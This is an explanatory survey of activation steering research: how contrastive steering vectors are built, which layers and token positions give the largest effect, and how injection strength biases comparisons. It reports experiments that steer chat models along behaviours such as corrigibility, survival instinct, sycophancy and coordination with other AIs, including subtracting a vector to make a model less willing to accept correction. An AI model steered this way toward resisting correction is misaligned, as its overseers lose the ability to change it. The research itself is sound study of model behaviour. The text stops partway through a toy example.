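# How layer, token position and model size change the effect of activation steering

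## How a steering vector is made and added to a model

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it or changing the prompt. While the model runs, a program adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between the input text and the next word. The weights don't change, so the original behaviour returns when the program stops adding the vector. Researchers have used the technique to make chat models more or less sycophantic, to make them honest when instructed to deceive, and to make a small, older model bring up weddings. The same vector can have a large effect at one place in a model and almost none at another.

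### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers. Meta's Llama 2 7B, with about 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and Llama 3.3 70B, with about 70 billion, has 80. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers often compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers in the model. Relative depth runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, so layer 13 of Llama 2 7B has a relative depth of about 0.4.

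*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Steering adds an outside vector to this sum. Later layers read it as part of the stream, and it stays there unless one of them cancels it.

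Part of each layer, called attention, reads information from the stream at one token and writes it into the stream at another. In models that generate text from left to right, information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. The stream at the last token of a question can therefore carry much information about the whole question, but the stream at the first token carries none about what follows. After the top layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

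A vector added at one token and one layer changes that token's activations in the remaining layers. Attention in those layers can carry its influence to later tokens, but not to earlier ones.

Training on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only predicts text. Developers train many base models further to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and the results are called instruction-tuned models, which include chat models. A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The chat template makes that sequence look like a conversation by using a fixed pattern of marker tokens to show where each message begins and ends. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, two chat models built on the same base can need different markers, and the wrong ones make a model perform far worse. Many templates end with a marker that opens the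 reply, and without it a model may continue the user's message. Markers can be used in steering because each one, like any other token, has its own residual stream, which an experimenter can read from or add to.

### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

The method dates from 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*, took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted the second prompt's activations at some layer from the first's. They multiplied the difference by a number and added it to the residual stream while the model, mainly GPT-2-XL, processed an unrelated prompt.

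A single pair gives a noisy vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs. Many later studies adopt or modify its method, contrastive activation addition (CAA). One of the target behaviours was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. A typical question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers want. Option A gives consent and option B withholds it.

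The experimenter makes two texts from this question, each containing the full question and both options inside the chat template. The experimenter also writes in the answer, ending one text with the letter A, the corrigible answer, and the other with B. The model processes each text, and the experimenter records the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Because the texts differ only in that token, any difference between the two recordings comes from which answer was given. To check that the letter conveys more than whether it is A or B, Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue writing after it. The model typically justified whichever answer it had been given.

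The experimenter does the same for every question in the set (290 for corrigibility, 1,000 for sycophancy) and averages the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [ h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter) ]

Here h is the residual stream at the answer letter and N is the number of questions. The average v is the steering vector. To use it, a program intervenes at the chosen layer while the model answers something new, and replaces the stream at each chosen token by

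h' = h + αv

The number α is the coefficient. A positive one pushes towards the behaviour, a negative one away from it.

A toy case with three dimensions shows what the averaging is for. Suppose the first coordinate tracks consent to being changed, the second tracks which letter the model has just read, and the third tracks the subject of the question. (Real activations have thousands of coordinates and none comes with a label.)

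| | Matching answer | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, where A is corrigible | (2, 1, 5) | (0, −1, 5) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Question 2, where B is corrigible | (3, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) | (4, −2, 0) |
| Average | | | (3, 0, 0) |

The subject cancels within each pair, but the answer letter cancels only across the two pairs, because A was the corrigible answer in one and B in the other. If A had been the corrigible answer in both, v would have pointed partly towards "say A".

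If the stream on a new question is (−1, 0.5, 4), adding the vector with α = 1 changes it to (2, 0.5, 4), and α = −1 changes it to (−4, 0.5, 4). The added vector is 3 units long and the original stream is about 4.2, so the relative strength, the first length divided by the second, is roughly 0.7. This ratio is useful because the size of the added vector depends on the length of v as well as the coefficient.

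Panickssery and colleagues tested the vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 50 corrigibility questions they had not used to make it. With coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.20, 0.64 and 0.91, respectively.

### Four choices behind "steering at layer 13"

Researchers choose which layer and token to take activations from, and which layer and token or tokens to add the vector to. The token that supplies the activations is called the extraction position, and the token or tokens that receive the vector are called the injection position. A phrase like "steering at layer 13" leaves most of these choices unspecified. Standard CAA uses the same layer for both steps but different tokens. It takes the vector from the answer letter and adds it to every token after the user's prompt.

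Other groups have chosen different token positions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, call their method CAA but add the vector at the last token only. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, use separate symbols for the position where they read the vector and the position where they add it, but in their main experiment both are the last token before the answer. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, average activations over the whole reply to make the vector.

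| Experiment | Tokens the vector comes from | Tokens it goes into |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | The two contrasting prompts | The start of the new prompt |
| Panickssery and colleagues | The answer letter | Every token after the prompt |
| Tan and colleagues | The answer letter | The last token |
| Gao and colleagues (main experiment) | The last token before the answer | The same token |
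| Herbster and colleagues | The average over the reply | The reply only, or prompt and reply |

A vector can also be added at a different layer from the one it was taken from. Panickssery and colleagues took a vector from layer 13, added it at other layers, and still got an effect at many of them. The layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not be the best one to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles sound and images as well as text, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) was most accurate at layer 27, while steering had its strongest effect at layer 20.

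A layer sweep is an experiment that steers at one layer at a time and compares the effects. It can make a new vector at each layer or use the same vector at every layer. If each layer has its own vector, a weak result may mean either that the vector is poor or that the layer responds poorly even to a good one. Using the same vector throughout means that only the injection layer varies. After either kind of sweep, the experimenter chooses an operating point, which is the combination of layer, injection positions and coefficient used in the rest of the experiment.

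### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the probability of the matching answer on questions with two options. Probability is limited to between 0 and 1, so steering changes it less when it is already near either limit. Tan and colleagues therefore preferred the logit difference, which is the logit of the matching letter minus the logit of the opposite one. If only the two letters are considered, a logit difference of m corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m) for the matching letter.

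If the layers above in the toy model turn each unit of the first coordinate into half a logit in favour of the corrigible letter, coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 give logit differences of −2, −0.5 and 1, in equal steps, and probabilities of 0.12, 0.38 and 0.73. On another question, where the model already favours the corrigible answer with a logit difference of 3, the same increase of 1.5 logits raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.99. The real corrigibility figures are also more even in logits than in probability. Subtracting the vector lowers the average probability by 0.44 and adding it raises it by 0.27, but in logits the two changes are about 2.0 and 1.7. This conversion is rough, because converting an average probability to logits doesn't give the exact average logit difference.

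Steerability is how much a behaviour changes per unit of steering. Tan and colleagues defined it as the slope of a least-squares line fitted to the mean logit difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect. The toy model has a steerability of 1.5.

A single slope for a whole dataset doesn't show how much the effect varies between questions. If half the questions had slopes of 1.5 and the other half −1.3, the average would be 0.1, and the vector would seem to have almost no effect even though it moved every answer. Across 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues found several in which nearly half the questions moved the wrong way. They also found that some behaviours were easier to steer when the matching answer was A and others when it was B, even though they had balanced the letters when making the vectors. The slope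 also depends on the vector's length. If the response is linear, doubling the length doubles the slope, so they rescaled vectors to a common length before comparing those made from differently worded prompts.

Everything so far relies on answer letters, and a vector can change which letter a model picks without changing the behaviour that letter stands for. Gao and colleagues made vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they reassigned the letters. Averaged over four models, the vectors pushed answers more towards the old letter than towards the old meaning under all five reassignments. This is a serious fault, but their method made it likely because each letter always had the same meaning, as in the toy case where A was the corrigible answer both times. When they averaged vectors made under all six assignments, the pull towards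 the old letter weakened in every model. The published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal also had about the same effect after A and B were swapped. The fault is therefore worth testing for, but it doesn't invalidate every multiple-choice result.

Another way to measure the effect is to let the model write freely and have a judge, usually another language model, score how strongly the text shows the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 score replies to open corrigibility questions on a scale up to 10, and the averages were 2.30, 2.82 and 4.70 at coefficients of −1, 0 and 1. Adding the vector changed the average score more than subtracting it did.

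A vector can work on one of the two kinds of test and fail on the other. Gao and colleagues retested the published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 chat models, using three judges whose median scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human ratings. The refusal vector strongly changed the A/B answers in both models but had no detectable effect on open replies. The sycophancy vector didn't raise the A/B score in either model, but it made open replies more sycophantic, clearly so in the 7B model. They used a coefficient of 1 for A/B answers and 2 for open replies, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. But the higher coefficient can't easily explain why the refusal vector had no detectable effect on open replies.

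In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat with the corrigibility vector. The model agreed to adopt a more formal tone when the question came with options A and B, but declined when they removed the options. This is weak evidence because it rests on one sampled reply in each format, under a system prompt (standing instructions at the head of the conversation) that told the model never to let users change it. Panickssery and colleagues print a steered reply to the same question, also without options and at the same coefficient, in which the model authorises the change.

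Judging a model's output can miss an effect of steering, because the text shows only the words that were picked and not how likely the alternatives were. Pres and colleagues steered the same model towards short-sighted choices and offered it a car now or a better one in a year. Steering made the short-sighted answer much more likely, even though the model answered that it would wait. At the deciding word, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could have given the opposite answer. Without steering, no short-sighted word was among the ten most likely.

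Panickssery and colleagues kept their coefficients small because larger ones degraded the generated text. The usable range is the set of coefficients large enough to change the behaviour and small enough to keep the output coherent. For some vectors, this range may be narrow or empty. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted replies, and they often abandoned the user's topic to display the trait. For some of the methods in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the trait and coherence scores both fall once the coefficient passes a certain size.

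Herbster and colleagues have the judge score coherence separately from the trait, from 0 to 100, and accept only operating points that keep at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered, well-behaved model. The coherence score covers fluency, structure and grammar, so a reply can score well and still be wrong or irrelevant. They therefore also test knowledge and general ability. They count repetition too, because a judge reading one reply at a time can miss it. In conversations of five to ten turns, adding the same vector at every token made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies.

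## Which layers give the largest effect

For behaviours such as sycophancy and corrigibility, tested with A/B questions in chat models, the best single layer usually lies between about a third and two-thirds of the way through the model. Other kinds of steering have worked best at other depths. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), steering models towards concepts such as Paris had the largest effect about 80% of the way through the model. In *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), adding vectors to the tokens that represent an image worked better at earlier layers.

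### Sweeps with A/B questions

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat at every layer in turn, with coefficients of −1 and 1. The effect was largest at layer 13 and adjacent layers in the 7B model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, which has 40 layers. They tested seven behaviours, each on 50 questions not used to make its vector: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

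The layer was chosen on the same 50 questions used to measure the effect, which can make the effect look somewhat larger than it is. This matters less for the position of the peak, because seven behaviours, each with its own questions, peaked at nearly the same layer. Relative depth may not be the right way to predict the best layer in another model. Layer 13 of 32 corresponds to layer 16 of 40, but the peak in the 13B model was a layer or two earlier.

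Tan and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep on 40 datasets, setting aside a tenth of each to choose the layer. The best layer was so consistent across datasets that they fixed one per model, layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Alibaba's 40-layer Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The Llama result matches the earlier one even though they added the vector only at the last token and measured logit differences instead of probabilities. Because they fixed the layer, their main results don't show how much any single dataset would have gained from a layer chosen for it.

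Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reused the seven CAA behaviours in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and searched in two stages. The first stage tried every layer at coefficients of −1 and 1 and found the one with the largest difference in the average probability of the matching answer. The second tested that layer and the four on either side of it at nine coefficients from −2 to 2. If B(α, ℓ) is the average probability of the matching answer with coefficient α at layer ℓ, the winning layer was the one with the largest value of

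G(ℓ) = max over α > 0 of [B(α, ℓ) − B(0, ℓ)] + max over α < 0 of [B(0, ℓ) − B(α, ℓ)]

The first term is the largest increase in the behaviour from adding the vector, and the second is the largest decrease from subtracting it. A layer that worked well in only one direction could therefore rank below one that worked fairly well in both. The comparison is also fairer than in the first stage because each layer uses its own best coefficients, whereas the first stage, like the CAA sweep, used the same coefficients at every layer. However, the finer search would have missed a second good region more than four layers from the first peak.

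| Experiment | Model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 14–15 | 0.35–0.38 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen 1.5 14B Chat | 40 | 21 | 0.53 |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B Chat | 32 | 11–13 | 0.34–0.41 |
| Raj | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 12–16 | 0.38–0.50 |
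| Raj | Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 13–15 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Raj | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 17–19 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Wu and colleagues | Five Qwen3 base models, 0.6B to 14B | 28–40 | Deepest of three compared | 0.8 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT 7B, image tokens | 32 | Effect falls with depth | Early |

Raj counts layers from 0 and divides the layer number by one less than the number of layers. The results, 0.35 to 0.52 for the Llama and Mistral models and 0.63 to 0.70 for Qwen2.5, are slightly higher than the figures in the table. Papers that count from 1 give the same layer a number one higher, so a difference of one layer between two studies, or about 0.03 in a 32-layer model, may come only from the numbering.

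Within each of Raj's models, the best layers for the seven behaviours fall within three to five neighbouring layers. In the three 32-layer models, layer 13 was best in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and behaviour. The order in which behaviours peak seems to vary between models. Survival instinct had the earliest peak in Llama 2, at layer 11, but the latest in Mistral and Qwen2.5. Sycophancy peaked at layer 12 in Llama 2 and at layer 16 in Llama 3.1. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since Raj chose the layers using small sets of questions, with as few as 68 for corrigibility.

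Raj also compared seven depths, from 0.25 to 0.75, at an equal relative strength of 0.20, and measured how much steering one behaviour changed the answers about another. Averaged over the four models, this side effect was a change in probability of about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. Unequal strength therefore can't fully explain why a layer in this region stands out, at least for side effects. The region with the strongest intended effect in most of these models is also where a vector disturbs other behaviours most.

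### Concepts, images and free writing

Wu and colleagues steered towards 24 concepts instead of behaviours, including cities, people, objects, animals and abstract ideas. To make a vector for Paris, they averaged the model's activations on a few sentences about the city and subtracted the average on neutral sentences. They added the vector while the model processed openings such as "My favourite ... is". The score was the change in the log-probability of words such as "Paris", "France" and "Eiffel", compared with words for a matched concept, in this case Tokyo.

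A search in five Qwen3 base models covered depths of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and relative strengths from 0.25 to 4. The best combination was chosen on some concepts and tested on the rest. The chosen depth was 0.8 in every model, but since that was the deepest option, the real peak could be even later. In a separate sweep of six depths from 0.4 to 0.9 in four models, the effect also peaked in the late layers. Neither search included depths below 0.4.

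That second sweep used a relative strength of 1, so the added vector was as long as the residual stream. Wu and colleagues' sample texts suggest that this is far too strong for writing. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the Paris vector at a depth of about 0.8 and a strength of 0.2 moved a story about a woman drinking her morning coffee to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At a strength of 0.35, the model wrote little except "Parisian" and "Paris". The sweep therefore compared layers at a strength well above the usable range, at least for this concept and model. The coffee story does show that steering at a late layer can work while the text stays readable, but there is no matching sample from a middle layer.

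The image experiment used LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into image tokens, which the language model reads together with the user's question. Rajaram and colleagues made 50 vectors, each from two randomly chosen classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and added them to every image token. A language model judged how well the answers described the target class and how coherent they were. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", LLaVA-NeXT described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting.

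Vectors of the same size had less effect in deeper layers. Rajaram and colleagues suspected that later layers no longer use the image tokens because attention has already moved their information to the text tokens. To test this, they zeroed the residual stream at all image tokens, one layer at a time. This badly damaged the answers in early layers, but after layer 12, at a depth of 0.38, it barely changed their coherence. Coherence is an imperfect measure, since a fluent description of the wrong picture could still score well, but the steering results are consistent with this finding.

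Simple classifiers could still identify the picture's class from the image tokens throughout the model, so the information was present even in layers where changing it had little effect. The best layer depends on which tokens receive the vector, because changing a token can only influence the answer while later tokens still attend to it. This result comes from one model, and other vision-language models may move information out of their image tokens at different depths.

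Results vary more in free writing than on A/B questions, even when all the steering happens in text. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied rank-1 steering, which here means adding a single vector at one layer, in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their 20 concepts ranged from sycophancy and evil to a habit of mentioning the sea or the Golden Gate Bridge. They steered at every fifth layer with coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, and had a language model score the replies.

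The layer where steering had the largest effect varied by concept. Some concepts could be steered across a wide range of layers and coefficients, while others could be steered only within a narrow range, and steering failed quickly outside it. An experiment that uses one layer for every concept can therefore make a concept look impossible to steer when a different layer would have worked.

Robertson and colleagues could partly predict which layers would give strong steering before they steered the model. For each concept, they had GPT-5 write five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions, then combined every pair with every question. At each layer, they took the difference between the activations for the two opposing instructions at the last token of the prompt, which gave 500 differences per layer. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between these differences (1 for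 identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). Layers with high average similarity were more likely to give strong steering.

They tested the prediction with an automatic search that tried 50 combinations of layer and coefficient. Limiting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The final scores hardly changed on average, but the limit clearly lowered them in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. High agreement can therefore help choose which layers to search, but it can't replace the search.

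The narrow peaks in the A/B sweeps may be partly due to their shared format, since both the vectors and the scores depend on answer letters. Robertson and colleagues instead used whole replies for both. If part of the A/B peak reflects where a model prepares its choice of letter, behaviours with little else in common would still peak at similar layers. Nobody has separated the two explanations in these experiments.

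### Whether the task or the measure explains the late peaks

The questions, behaviours and scoring don't explain the late peak in Qwen2.5, because Raj gave all four models the same questions about the same seven behaviours and scored them in the same way. The cause must lie in the models or in their chat templates, which differed because each model needs its own. The number of layers doesn't explain the late peak either, since Qwen2.5 7B has four fewer layers than the others, yet its best layers have higher numbers.

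Two other Qwen models fit the pattern. Qwen 1.5 14B peaked later than Llama 2 7B on the datasets Tan and colleagues tested on both models. In the *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* experiment, steering in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was strongest at layer 20 of 28, a depth of 0.71. Late peaks may be common in Qwen models, but three examples that differ in size and training are too few to establish this, and none of these experiments shows why.

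The peak near 0.8 is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues also used Qwen models for their main search, so the model family could explain part of it, but probably not all. Raj's best layers for Qwen2.5 are closer to 0.6 than to 0.8, and Wu and colleagues' search covered both depths. But the two experiments also differ in almost every other way. One used base models and vectors from sentences, while the other used chat models and vectors from answer letters. Their steering strengths and scores differed too.

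The score is a plausible cause. A vector made from sentences about Paris may directly raise the logit of the word "Paris", and it can do this from a late layer because few layers remain to alter it. This would not help on an A/B test, where the matching letter varies and the model has to turn the steered tendency into the right letter for each question, which takes further processing. Testing this explanation would require comparing word-like concepts with behaviours at every layer of one model, at the same relative strength. Neither Raj nor Wu and colleagues made this comparison.

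Even small changes in scoring can affect which setting scores best. Robertson and colleagues had three judge models score the same replies from Gemma 3 27B, produced with 39 combinations of layer and coefficient. The same combination scored best with all three judges for 9 of the 20 concepts, while for 4 concepts a different combination scored best with each judge. Some of these differences may be only in the coefficient, not the layer. The best scores for each concept still correlated at 0.90 or higher between judges, so the measured strength of steering depended much less on the judge than the best combination did.

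A layer chosen with A/B questions may also be a poor choice for free writing. Raj kept the layers and coefficients from the A/B tests and had a judge score open-ended replies from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the average was 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. The hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Raj didn't repeat the layer search on open-ended replies, so the problem could be the choice of layer or the vector itself.

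### Whether rewording the questions moves the peak

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether the best layer stays the same when the questions used to make the vector are reworded without changing their meaning. They altered the questions with programs that replace words with synonyms, introduce typing errors or fill gaps with another language model's suggestions. These programs search for the changes that harm steering most, so the test is much harsher than ordinary differences in phrasing. Le and Le made new vectors from the altered questions, using six sets of yes/no questions about personality and goals and five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters.

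They picked layers with LayerNavigator, a 2025 method that, like the agreement measure above, predicts the best layer from activations without any steering. Its score for a layer is the sum of two terms:

S = D + C

D measures how well the activations for matching and opposite answers separate, and C measures how consistently individual pairs align with the overall steering direction. Across three models and three datasets, rewording moved the top-scoring layer by an average of 0.7 to 6.7 layers for vectors made from mean differences, as in CAA. The shift reached 20 layers for vectors made with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most.

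A change in the predicted layer doesn't prove that the layer with the largest effect has changed, so Le and Le also steered at every layer to find that layer directly. With the original questions, the layer predicted for mean-difference vectors was within two layers of the best one in eight of nine cases. After rewording, the gap between the predicted and best layers in Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, grew to about 9, 15 and 17 layers on the three datasets.

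On the conscientiousness dataset, the predicted best layer was at first one layer from the real peak. Rewording the questions moved the prediction by only 3 layers but left it 15 layers from the real peak, so the real peak must have moved by at least 11 layers on average. This is the clearest sign in the results that wording can change the best layer as well as make a method for predicting it less accurate. However, the peak may not have been very pronounced. Even with the original questions, steering raised the average probability of the target answer only from 0.81 to 0.87, and when the effect is that weak, small differences between layers can decide which one ranks first.

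### How far "middle layers" holds as a rule

For behaviours in chat models, the middle layers are a sound place to begin a sweep. Every A/B sweep in the table peaked between 0.34 and 0.68 of the model's depth. These sweeps cover models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all use vectors made from answer letters.

The rule is too loose to pick an exact layer. Applying the depth of 0.41 from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B gives layer 11 or 12, but the best layer for most behaviours in Qwen2.5 7B is 18. The search should start earlier for image tokens and extend to a depth of at least 0.9 for concepts tied to particular words. For traits in free writing, concepts differ enough that each needs its own layer sweep, scored on the kind of text the vector is meant to change.

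## How injection strength distorts comparisons between layers

Even when a layer sweep uses the same coefficient throughout, the effective strength of the intervention varies by layer. Residual stream vectors usually have a much larger norm in late layers than in early ones, so adding a vector of fixed length changes their direction less in late layers. A weak result can mean that the layer responds poorly or just that the added vector was too small for that layer. Similarly, incoherent text can mean just that the vector was too large.

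### Why only relative strength matters

Each layer adds its output to the stream, and the sum tends to grow. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the stream's length rose exponentially with depth in every model tested, although models from the same family followed different patterns. In GPT-2-XL, the length grows by about 4.5% per layer on average, which makes the stream roughly eight times as long after 48 layers. *Selective Steering* (2026) reports less even growth in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, with a fast rise in the early layers, a stable stretch in the middle and a sharp rise near the output.

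A layer doesn't use this growing vector as it stands. It has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately, and each part first normalises its input. A common method, RMSNorm, rescales every input to the same length:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x and d is its number of coordinates. (Models also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, which doesn't affect the argument.) Steering changes the input from h to h + αv. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by ‖h‖ gives, for a positive coefficient,

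(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = (ĥ + ηv̂) / ‖ĥ + ηv̂‖

where ĥ and v̂ are h and v rescaled to length 1, and η = |α|·‖v‖ / ‖h‖. The two original lengths now appear only in η, which is the relative strength. In practice, experimenters usually replace ‖h‖ with r, the typical length of the stream at that layer:

η = |α|·‖v‖ / r

If v is at right angles to the stream, the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and steering turns the stream by arctan η. A vector of length 10 turns a stream of length 50 by about 11 degrees, but one of length 200 by only about 3. Turning the longer stream by 11 degrees would take a vector of length 40. If v isn't at right angles to the stream, part of it only lengthens or shortens the stream. With η at 0.2, a vector at 60 degrees to the stream turns it by about 9 degrees rather than 11.

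Using one typical stream length per layer is a fair approximation, at least for last tokens. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports stream lengths at the last token of 5,918 question–answer pairs, and in the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of each token's own stream, so it doesn't need the approximation.

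Some experiments suggest that η is also the more useful unit in practice. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and one of 2 in a Llama model gave the same relative strength, about 0.14, and had qualitatively similar effects on moral reasoning. Raj found that relative strength also correlates with damage to the models, measured as the increase in their prediction error on Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82 across 56 operating points). The same unit problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes.

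### Why the ratio has to be measured

A CAA vector is an average difference between residual streams, and these differences usually grow as the stream does. A fixed coefficient therefore weakens less across layers than it would if the vectors all had the same length. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives lengths for a Qwen model that handles images as well as text. Over layers 22 to 24, the stream's average length ranged from about 244 to 391, while vectors for the difference between emotional and neutral scenes ranged from 33 to 59. If the shortest vector belongs to the layer with the shortest stream, and the longest vector to the layer with the longest, a coefficient of 1 gives relative strengths of 0.14 and 0.15, so the vector's growth almost cancels the stream's. These figures cover only three layers of one model, and the two may not grow together elsewhere.

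Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer, but kept the natural differences in length between layers. A coefficient of 1 then adds roughly the typical difference between a matching and an opposite answer at that layer. This is a sensible unit because it keeps the change close to differences that the model produces. In FearCaut-Qwen, a vector as long as the residual stream activation would have been about seven times as long as the natural difference.

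It still doesn't guarantee equal relative strength, or the best strength, at every layer. Panickssery and colleagues warn that their choice of layer could be biased if different layers need different coefficients, because they chose the best layer with a constant coefficient and tried other coefficients only at that layer.

Adding a vector of the same absolute length at every layer creates a different bias. *VIAS* (2026), a study of steering models to comply with organisations' values, compares six depths from 0.35 to 0.78, adding a vector of length 8 at each. If the stream grows over that range, the vector is weaker relative to the stream at later layers. The same problem could explain part of the decline that Rajaram and colleagues saw when they added vectors of equal size to image tokens at deeper layers. It can't explain the result of their zeroing test, which adds no vector.

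### A fixed grid that was too strong in one model and too weak in another

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with features from sparse autoencoders in *Look Before You Steer*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is called a feature and can be added to the stream as a steering vector. For each feature, Khan and colleagues tried eight coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

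| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 0.77 | 12 of 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 0.85 | 27 of 100 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 0.92 | No usable figure, because the text collapsed |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.48 | 2 of 75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 0.86 | 46 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 0.47 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 0.72 | 0 of 300 |

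The same grid of injection strengths was too strong near the output of the 2B model and too weak for nearly half the features near the output of the 9B model. Khan and colleagues conclude that future experiments should calibrate the grid for each layer.

Their explanation of the collapse is less convincing. They report that the 2B model's residual stream has a norm of about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, and argue that a given coefficient therefore applies 2.5 times as much force at layer 24. But their steering formula adds αv without scaling it, so the same coefficient is weaker relative to the stream where the norm is larger. If their code also multiplied the coefficient by the norm, the relative strength would be the same at both layers. The larger norm doesn't explain why the text collapsed at layer 24 in either case.

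The grid also makes Khan and colleagues' main finding harder to interpret. Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, but this relationship weakened near the output. They call this weakening a depth boundary. In the 2B model, the rank correlation between crowding and the required coefficient was −0.29 at layer 20, −0.51 at layer 22 and −0.13 at layer 24, where it was indistinguishable from zero. In the 9B model, it weakened from −0.55 at layer 20 to −0.33 at layer 36. Only 54 features remained for this calculation at each model's deepest layer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the true relationship at layer 36 may be stronger than measured, so the grid may account for part of the boundary.

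### Why more steering can produce less of the behaviour

*What Can We Actually Steer?* tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. The coefficient at which the trait score peaks can differ between layers. Suppose one layer scores 60 at a coefficient of 1 and declines after that, while another scores 40 at 1 and 80 at 3. If the layers are compared only at 1, the first looks better, although the second can reach a higher score.

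Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this pattern with a simplified model in which steering changes every logit in a straight line. If token z starts with logit a and gains b for each unit of the coefficient, its probability p changes according to

d(log p)/dα = b − b̄

where b̄ is the average of b over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability towards tokens with a large b, so b̄ keeps rising. Once b̄ exceeds a token's own b, that token becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the largest b escape this.

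In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "the", "pleasant" and "joy" start with logits of 4, 1 and −2. Steering with a vector for joy leaves the logit of "the" unchanged, but adds 1 to "pleasant" and 2 to "joy" per unit of injection strength.

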